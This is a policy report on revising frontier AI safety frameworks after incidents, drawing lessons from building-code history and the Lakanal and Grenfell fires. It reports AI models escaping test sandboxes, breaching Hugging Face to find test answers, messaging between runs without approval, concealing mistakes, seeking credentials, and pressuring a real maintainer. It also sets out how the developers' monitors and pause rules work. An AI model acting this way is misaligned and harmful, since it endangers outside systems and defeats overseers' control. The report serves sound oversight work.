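# How to revise frontier AI safety frameworks after incidents and near misses

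## Safety frameworks, building codes and how each is changed

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models states which severe risks it tests for, which test results would call for action and what that action will be. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California has since passed a law requiring large developers to write, publish and follow one.

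Developers often revise their frontier AI safety frameworks, but deciding how to revise them after an incident or near miss is harder. In an incident, an AI system or its safeguards fail, and harm or unauthorised access results. In a near miss, a safeguard fails or someone bypasses it, but chance or a later safeguard prevents serious harm.

People have long rewritten building and fire codes after failures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, has investigated building failures for more than 50 years. In short, according to NIST's *Understanding Building Codes*, codes change after a building fails to protect its occupants, or comes close to failing, and organisations work out why. The comparison with AI safety frameworks is useful but has limits, some of them serious.

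### What a safety framework contains

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different terms for much the same parts: risk categories, capability thresholds within each category, safeguards for each threshold, an approval procedure and a clause on updating.

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by automating cyberattacks from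 end to end against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical when it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. They cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage, and the automation of research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the category in which OpenAI designated its first Critical model, Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The same event can therefore bear on a threshold in one developer's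 framework and on none in another's.

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one, staff must review a safety case before an external launch, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A safety case is a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extends the review to large-scale internal use. In April 2026, it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, to catch less extreme risks sooner.

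The companies themselves give final approval. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which studies the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the board, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how risky other developers' models already are.

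### When each framework is due to change

OpenAI wrote a further document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is the only one of the four documents in the table that lists incidents among the reasons to review the framework.

| Framework | Stated occasion for an update or review | Incidents as a reason |
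|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (Anthropic) | "continually update the RSP as we learn more about AI capabilities and risks" | Not named |
| Preparedness Framework 2 (OpenAI) | Review "at least once a year" | Not named |
| Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | Assessment "at least once every 12 months" | "other incidents affecting the industry", as one factor among several |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (Flynn and colleagues) | "new research, stakeholder input and lessons from implementation" | Not named in the company's announcement |

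Even under the Frontier Governance Framework, an incident is something for OpenAI's lawyers to consider, and no one has to open a review by a certain date. Other clauses come closer to an obligation but apply to something narrower than the framework. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected". Many incidents would meet that description, but the company could complete the review without changing its risk categories, thresholds or approval procedure. Similarly, a serious incident may lead OpenAI to update its report on a particular model under the Frontier Governance Framework without changing the framework itself.

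Anthropic's change log shows what prompts revisions in practice. The company has issued nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026, and none of the logged entries gives an incident as the reason. Some changes came from readers. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI progress has doubled its pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling here means two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double pace would bring 9 × 9, or 81-fold. After readers pointed out that the earlier wording could also mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, Anthropic clarified it in April. It revised the threshold again in July, this time to settle what happens if progress holds steady only because AI is making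 up for a slowdown elsewhere. (The threshold would not count as crossed.)

An earlier revision did follow a small lapse. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of past versions that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. In the next version of the policy, it extended the interval to six months on the grounds that the shorter one led to rushed testing. The change may well have been right, but the company broke its own rule, judged the breach harmless and relaxed the rule without any outside decision.

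OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, it said it was rewriting the document (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) after an unreleased model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and Astra had come near the Critical cybersecurity threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

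### How a model code changes

In the United States, state and local governments set most building codes. Few write their own from scratch, and most start from a model code, which a private body drafts and which has no legal force until a government adopts it. The main drafter is the International Code Council (ICC), a non-profit that issues a new edition of its codes every three years.

Anyone may propose a change. A committee of about a dozen volunteer experts, chosen by the ICC, holds public hearings where anyone may testify, then approves, amends or rejects each proposal. A public comment period follows, then a second hearing, where a much larger group of government members, most of them building officials, votes on the final text. Publication typically comes a year later. According to Mathewson's *A History of U.S. Building Codes*, each member jurisdiction has between 4 and 12 votes,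 depending on its population, and the ICC has moved its energy code to a different process, in which committees make the final decision. The ICC has also changed parts of the procedure for its 2027 editions.

Technical standards sit beneath the model codes and cover matters such as sprinklers, exit signs and structural steel. Bodies such as the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes the National Electrical Code, write these standards. According to NIST, a new edition of a standard usually appears every three to six years. Committees work under guidelines from the American National Standards Institute, which call for a balance of builders, manufacturers, officials and researchers so that no one group dominates. The committee votes on proposals from the public and its own members, issues a draft for comment, and must answer every comment with either a technical explanation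 or a change to the text. At the NFPA, members can then vote on points still in dispute before a Standards Council issues the standard.

A lesson from a fire may have to be written into a standard, then into a model code, and then adopted by a state legislature or city council. A new standard can support a proposal to change the model code, but does not guarantee that members of the International Code Council will accept the proposal. A committee that runs out of time on a question can hold it over to the next edition.

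In England, ministers make the building regulations, and the government also issues the Approved Documents, which give guidance on how to comply. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own regulations and guidance. The guidance refers to standards from private bodies, but the United Kingdom has no private council that drafts a complete code every three years for governments to adopt, as the United States does. Government decides when to reopen a rule, so a revision can be quicker than in the American system, but no fixed schedule requires one.

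### Limits of the comparison

The most obvious difference is who makes the changes. In the ICC system, the people who propose a change, the committee that hears it, the officials who vote on it and the legislators who adopt it are largely different people. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and its board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the leadership decides. A developer can therefore drop a commitment it has come to regard as unworkable. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it stopped promising to bring its own models' risks down to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company would not keep, but it also raises the concern that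 other developers would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

Safety frameworks also have to change faster than building codes, and the ICC's three-year cycle would be far too slow for them. OpenAI issued its first framework in late 2023 and first designated a model as Critical, the highest threshold, on 1 September 2026, less than one ICC cycle later. Only 25 days before that designation, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) had said that the company could not rule out that the model, Astra, had reached Critical. Developers can move faster than any code council, and Anthropic issued five versions of its framework in five months, but part of the time they save is time that a council would spend hearing objections.

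Frontier AI developers also have few comparable incidents to draw on, whereas building officials and insurers have large numbers of fires in broadly similar buildings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, notes that nuclear engineers often base their risk estimates on historical rates of component failure. Estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numbers that do exist often come from expert opinion. The Forum also notes that AI frameworks have to address deliberate misuse more than aviation safety rules do. This matters for revision because an attacker, unlike a fire, can study a new safeguard and change tactics.

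Finally, AI models differ from one another more than buildings do. While a finding about stair width in one office tower is likely to hold in the next, a finding about one model may not hold for its successor, or even for the same model in a new setting. OpenAI treats a change in deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, as a possible reason to repeat its assessment. It also treats any single capability measurement as a lower bound, because the same model may later do more with better tools and techniques.

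These differences mainly weaken lessons that depend on counting, such as how likely a failure is to recur. They affect lessons about procedure less, because a developer could accept proposals from anyone, answer every comment in public and explain each rejected change without statistics on past failures.

### The selection problem in code history

Mathewson opens with a common saying in the trade, "Building codes are written in blood." It fairly describes where many rules came from, but it is weak evidence of how disasters affect rules, because histories of codes rarely cover deadly fires that left the code unchanged.

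A list of fires that led to new rules cannot show what share of all fires led to a rule change. Twenty such fires would be 80 per cent of the total if there were 25 comparable fires in the period, but only 1 per cent if there were 2,000. The list also cannot show what share of rule changes followed a fire unless it includes the changes that had other causes. Near misses are even harder to count, because a fire that goes out by itself may leave no record.

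Mathewson's own account includes cases that do not fit the saying. Colonial governments restricted wooden houses, but people kept building them and fires kept destroying them for centuries. In the 1920s, complaints about construction costs led the federal government to set up a committee on building codes. Designers and builders who worked across state lines pressed for the common housing code of 1971, and an energy crisis led to the model energy code of 1977.

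It is already difficult to attribute changes in AI safety frameworks to particular events. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. Yet the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A later history could easily record the breach as the cause of the rewrite and leave out Astra. A more reliable record would start with a list of incidents and near misses compiled before anyone knew which would matter, then trace what each one changed, if anything.

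## The AI incidents of 2026 and what developers changed afterwards

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is unusually well documented publicly, so it is a good case for tracing what an incident changed. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

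### From the first warning to disclosure

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. "Agents" are AI models that use software tools to work through a task on their own.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet against the rules of their runs | Leaders of the security response were still unaware of the significance on 5 July |
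| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal software service, and staff found signs of an administrator-level compromise | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and resumed evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing until 19 July |
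| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised a new alert | Staff began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation entirely |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach |
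| 23–25 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives |

OpenAI blocked the evaluation 55 days after the internal team's observation, 23 days after the first alert, and 15 days after opening a security incident over the outage. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

Tests of hacking ability produce suspicious activity by design, so the June alert may have looked routine once staff traced it to one. But the responders had also found agents communicating through a channel nobody had approved, so by the end of June two groups at OpenAI had seen the unauthorised messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the messaging or its significance.

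Staff treated the outage as a security fault. They closed the weaknesses they had found, reported one to the software's maker and restarted the evaluations. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet, because the fixes had not changed the models' tendency to look for other routes. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and later as a case of misalignment, in which models pursue a task by means their developers did not intend.

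Even the line between a near miss and an incident depended on facts that came out later. In May, the internal team saw a safeguard fail without apparent harm. OpenAI's investigation then found that, on 26 May, other agents had used outsiders' Hugging Face accounts without permission, which makes the episode an incident. (The company has found no evidence linking that activity to the July breach.)

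Details of the incident became public over five weeks. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the escape and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention the May observation or the June alert. A week later it added that the models had also used accounts on four other services. The missed warnings became public on 26 August (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026), the same day that METR and Redwood Research published an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. Anyone who had revised a framework based on the July statement would have tightened containment without addressing the failure to pass warnings on.

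### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began with emergency measures. On 20 July, it cut off outbound network access for all workloads in the affected research environment, then restored access for some of them case by case. It reported that it had shut down every run of the research model's family by 23 July, but staff later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Finding every copy of a model is evidently difficult. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

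On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The largest planned run was still on hold at that point, while smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* discussed resuming frontier training with stronger containment, including environments with no internet connection.

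**Monitoring.** Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its best models and frontier training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

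OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run a model rather than update it. If a test takes 1,000 hours of processor time, monitoring adds about 200. The percentage applies only to monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computing power, because the requirement does not cover everything the company runs. The overhead also varies substantially between workloads.

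OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A response that meets both targets could therefore take up to an hour.

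The rule reverses the default followed on 27 June, when staff let an evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. To continue under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, but the alert was correct. It is less clear whether the rule would have applied, because the June alert came from a network security tool and someone would still have had to classify the activity as a likely breach of a critical boundary.

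The rule is also less strict than some reports suggest. Fortune described procedures that call for an immediate pause, but OpenAI's own phrase is "expected to pause", and its technical report gives paged staff "the option to end" an experiment. In August, the company said it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page. By November, one kind of case no longer depended on human judgement. Training jobs now stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research workloads, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so detection and deliberation now take up most of the hour.

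OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, if they had been running in July. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how well the monitors would detect new kinds of behaviour. OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to improve its detection of the same kinds of behaviour in past runs. If the live monitors include those improvements, they should do well on the incident that prompted them. An earlier page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do in June.

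OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, how severe each one is and which teams must take part. It will also specify who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The planned triggers include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, both of which OpenAI staff had seen before the breach. Of all the changes, this one most directly concerns the failure to connect the May, June and July warnings. OpenAI listed the protocol under "Changes made" but described most of it in the future tense, so it was still largely a plan in August.

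**Disclosure.** Three weeks after the technical report, OpenAI announced a procedure for making such events public. Any employee may flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI says it will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Employees who want a case disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers disagree. Complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower track, so probably neither deadline would have applied to the Hugging Face breach.

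At the same time, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in which models had concealed mistakes, sought credentials without authorisation, put files on the public internet or communicated between environments that were supposed to be separate. The earliest dated from October 2025, seven months before the first warning in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI may have recognised that earliest incident's importance only later.

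### The Preparedness Framework since August

OpenAI has made these changes but, as far as the public record shows, has not issued a new version of its Preparedness Framework. In August, OpenAI described a plan to "evolve" the framework and bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, which the press called a rewrite. More than three months later, version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be current. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's newsroom page, *Safety*, include a new edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but no new framework.

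OpenAI has already published much of the material for a revised framework. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also said it was working on "a framework to codify these practices", which could mean a new Preparedness Framework or a separate document. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards in research, internal deployment and external deployment, along with incident response and disclosure. Until OpenAI consolidates these posts, readers have to piece together its current rules from several places, and the existing Preparedness Framework's approval and review clauses may not cover all of them.

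The breach also exposed a gap that new thresholds alone would not close. Version 2 of the framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, so the requirement did not apply to either of the models that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and the first model it designated Critical was Astra, which had no part in the breach.

Requiring every safeguard at every stage would interfere with capability testing. OpenAI deliberately switches some safeguards off in cybersecurity evaluations to measure the most a model can do. A revised framework would have to allow for that and set separate requirements for containing and monitoring such tests.

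It is unclear who is drafting the revision. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### Which event caused which change

On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that it was not reacting to Hugging Face "specifically". Eight days later, OpenAI wrote in its summary of the investigation that it was strengthening safeguards "in response to this incident and, separately," because of Astra's capabilities. The two statements appear to conflict, but both can be true if "specifically" means "only".

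The changes may also have other explanations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly attributed the slowdown in training to "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models, in remarks quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. According to the technical report, many of the alignment methods were in development well before the incident. The headline of *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to the breach, but the article's summary links it to Astra.

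OpenAI reached its first finding about Astra on 6 August, so that finding cannot have prompted the emergency measures of 20 to 25 July. OpenAI says that after the finding it began requiring monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. But it announced the wider monitoring, the 30-minute rule and the plan to revise the framework after both events, so the timing doesn't show how much each event contributed to those changes.

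Individual rules are therefore easier to trace than a whole package. For each rule, a developer could record when it was decided, the event or evidence behind it and the failure it is meant to prevent. This record would be most useful when someone proposed relaxing a rule. For example, if OpenAI wanted to cut the 20% monitoring overhead, reviewers would need to know whether to test the reduced monitoring against a repeat of the July breach, a model with Astra's abilities or both.

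Accounts of the underlying cause also differ. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic cybersecurity controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that insufficient controls and faster-than-expected progress had both contributed. If the experts are right, the most useful revision would be a minimum security standard for every test environment, whatever the model's rating. If unexpected progress was the larger factor, developers would also need to test models earlier and leave a wider margin below each threshold. OpenAI's own chronology offers some support for each view. Staff missed warnings they could have acted on, but the models also found previously unknown software flaws.

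### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reported. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a press article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, reports that an independent testing company had misconfigured Meta's test and left the model with internet access. A framework that covers only a developer's own facilities would miss that failure, so the containment rules need to bind outside testers as well.

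Anthropic's disclosure does not closely match any threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy; the nearest is the one for sabotage. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect before the Hugging Face breach became public, so the later disclosures cannot have influenced it.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. During the test, the model targeted a real software project and pressured the person who maintained it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

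The institute then replayed the scenario under different conditions. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they said more often that they were in a test. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from recognising the test, and might not carry over to real use.

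OpenAI ran a comparable exercise after its own breach and got a more encouraging result. It built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production. The two findings are compatible because the models and settings differed, and a full production setup changes far more than one added fact does. But they suggest that a developer should not assume a written warning will restrain a model. Before adding such a warning to its framework as a safeguard, the developer can rerun the incident many times with and without the warning and compare the results.

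## Deciding which incidents and near misses must trigger a review

A review trigger is a condition, written in advance, that requires someone to reconsider the safety framework. Without one, whoever receives a warning decides whether to do so, and may prefer to leave the framework unchanged. The British government's response to a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, shows how long a warning can go unanswered when no trigger exists.

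### From Lakanal House to Grenfell Tower

The Lakanal House fire killed six people on 3 July 2009. It spread down the building as well as up, which investigators thought unusual. The government's fire guidance, Approved Document B, did not specifically cover downward spread. Eleven days after the fire, before anyone had tested the building's outer wall panels, the official responsible for the guidance wrote that he saw no need to change it, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*. Two weeks later, he stopped further site visits by BRE, the research body investigating for the government. BRE tested the panels in November for the police and the fire brigade, and they burned so badly that staff feared for their equipment. A researcher probably told the official about the result by telephone, but nobody put the warning in writing.

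In December, the head of the London Fire Brigade suggested that the government ask housing providers to check their panels. The department sent councils a general reminder of the guidance instead.

The inquests, which ended in March 2013, found that the panels fell short of the fire rating in the guidance, but that panels meeting the rating would not have stopped the fire from reaching the next flat. Officials concentrated on the first finding, which suggested that builders had broken the rule, rather than the second, which suggested that the rule was too weak.

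The coroner, Kirkham (2013), asked the department to review the guidance, particularly on the spread of fire over external walls. The department had 56 days to say what action it would take or explain why it would take none. The Secretary of State, Pickles (2013), replied just before the deadline and promised a new edition of the guidance in 2016/17, but did not say whether he accepted each recommendation. He later thought that he had accepted the one on external walls, but an official had told a junior minister in a 2014 briefing that the government had rejected it.

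The law set a deadline for the reply but not for the review, which was repeatedly delayed. The coroner had asked for a review of one part of the guidance, but officials chose to rewrite all of it. In 2015, they merged the rewrite into a wider programme expected to end in October 2019. One reason was that the government had a policy of removing existing regulations whenever it added new ones, and a larger package gave officials more to remove.

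Three junior ministers inherited the work in turn, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found little evidence that their first briefings explained the coroner's recommendations. The department had no procedure for recording such recommendations or tracking progress on them. Officials asked ministers for permission to publish research that the review depended on, but marked the requests "routine". The Secretary of State told the Inquiry he had felt the change "wasn't immediately urgent" (Inside Housing, *Former minister admits scepticism over Lakanal recommendations*).

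A cross-party group of MPs wrote to the department at least 14 times between March 2014 and April 2017, and some of the letters warned about combustible materials in external walls. The official responsible for the guidance told a colleague, "we'll do it when we're ready". A minister approved a discussion paper in April 2017, but the department had still not published it on 14 June, the day of the Grenfell Tower fire. The fire killed 72 people, according to the UK Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On*.

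A prompt review of the Lakanal House fire might not have prevented the Grenfell Tower fire. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry accepts that Lakanal House had features that were not directly relevant to Grenfell, and says only that the lessons might have made the rules clearer and more robust before the tower's refurbishment. A better trigger alone would not have helped, because six deaths would meet almost any definition of a serious incident. The department also needed one person responsible for the review, a written decision to accept or reject each recommendation, a deadline for the work itself, and a handover whenever a minister or official left.

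### Why organisations discount near misses

If six deaths did not produce a timely review, an event that harms nobody is even easier to dismiss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that people judge near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. In their first study, students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and the failed manager significantly lower, although chance had made the difference between a near miss and a failure.

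In the later experiments, participants saw data on how often a failure occurred, and one group also read about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses reduced the risk people felt without necessarily changing the risk they calculated. Asking staff for a probability may therefore not correct the error, because they can give the right number and still act as if the danger had passed.

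A run of harmless failures is often weak evidence of safety. Suppose that each time an AI agent escapes its test environment, there is a 10 per cent chance of serious harm. Five escapes would then have a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of causing no serious harm. A team with that record might conclude that escapes are harmless, even though the next one would still carry a 10 per cent chance of serious harm.

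How people describe a near miss also affects how they respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for hurricanes and for deep-water oil drilling. The experiments tested individual choices, so they do not show how a company would revise a policy, but they support an easy addition to the incident form, a question about what would have happened if the last thing that prevented harm had been absent.

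Developers should also ask whether a safeguard or chance prevented harm. If a second safeguard worked as designed, the event is some evidence that the system can tolerate a failure. If an agent reached a server and happened to find nothing valuable there, the event offers no such evidence.

### Whether minor events predict major ones

The usual argument for tracking near misses is based on the accident pyramid. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers took this to mean that reducing the many small events at the bottom of the pyramid would also reduce the rare disasters at the top.

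Critics object that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and that the ratio varies between industries. A more serious objection is that minor and major accidents often have different causes, so better footwear can reduce falls without preventing chemical leaks. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

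The same mistake is possible with fires. One of the ministers who inherited the Approved Document B review got the impression from his first briefings in 2016 that policy was working, because fire deaths were falling. Falling deaths were a poor measure of the danger from combustible walls on tall buildings, which could stay hidden until one of those buildings burned.

Minor events are most useful when they share a mechanism with the disaster a framework is meant to prevent. Suppose a developer logs 330 events in a year, 30 of which involve agents escaping containment. Eliminating 150 of the others would nearly halve the total without reducing the risk of an escape. A review trigger based on the number of escapes, rather than the total, would account for this.

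### Four ways to define a trigger

A trigger based on deaths, injuries or financial loss is simple and hard to dispute, but it prompts a review only after harm has occurred. It also fails when the developer can see a dangerous event but not its consequences. If a model gives someone real help with a biological weapon, for example, any harm will occur outside the developer's systems. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds this weakness in both California's law and the EU AI Act, which in most cases require reporting only after harm has occurred. The paper proposes a short list of events that should always be escalated, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of the developer's control. The World Health Organization similarly requires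 notification of even a single case of smallpox.

A framework can require a review whenever a safeguard fails. This rule catches near misses because it applies even if a second safeguard holds. The unauthorised messages that OpenAI staff saw in May 2026 would have triggered a review under this rule. However, it works only where the developer already has a safeguard, so it can miss a kind of behaviour that nobody expected.

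A safety case consists of claims and the evidence for them. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes treating any event that weakens one of those claims as an incident. A developer might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security expertise to find and exploit software flaws. If such a customer used the model to do this, the proposal would require the developer to notify a government agency within 24 hours, even if the customer damaged nothing.

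This definition is attractive because the developer decides in advance what would prove it wrong. Even one weakened claim can matter. Suppose a safety case depends on four independent claims and the developer is 99 per cent confident in each, so it is about 96 per cent confident that all four hold. If an event reduces its confidence in one claim to 90 per cent, its confidence in all four falls to about 87 per cent, and the chance that at least one is false more than triples, from about 4 to 13 per cent.

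But almost any new evidence weakens some claim slightly, so a developer has to say how much weakening should trigger a review. A developer could also write claims so vague that no event would contradict them. Ortega limits the proposal to national security risks from publicly deployed models, which would exclude the Hugging Face breach. He notes, though, that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use.

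A safety case also covers only the risks its writers thought of. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, criticise earlier versions of five developers' frameworks for this. They point to the petroleum industry, where investigators use incidents and near misses to identify and document risks the organisation had not recognised. A framework therefore needs a separate trigger for events that fit none of its categories.

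Some events are minor on their own but serious when repeated. Gomez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which at the peak was used to make about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised deepfakes an hour. One image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, while the whole pattern scores four or five. EU rules already require financial firms to count computer failures together when they share a root cause, and AI developers could do the same.

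Gomez and colleagues tested a framework combining several of these designs on ten cases. It escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. The discarded cases included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they class as a near miss, and a company's failure to pass on a credible warning. Their framework is meant for deciding whether an event needs an international response, a much higher bar than an internal review, so a developer that used it to trigger internal reviews should reconsider the discarded cases.

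Some harms occur continuously, so a trigger that applied whenever they were present would always be active, and staff would learn to ignore it. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance for such harms, as banks do for fraud losses, and acting when their rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally.

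METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice, goes further than the developers' frameworks on this point. It lists serious incidents and near misses as grounds for reassessing the framework, including those involving similar models from other companies. But the event must be "likely to indicate" that a model's risks are unacceptable, which is close to what the reassessment is meant to determine. A lower bar, such as reasonable doubt about whether the risks are still acceptable, would let staff start the review without first answering that question. The template also sets no deadline for starting the reassessment, although it sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

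### What each design would catch among METR's 44 incidents

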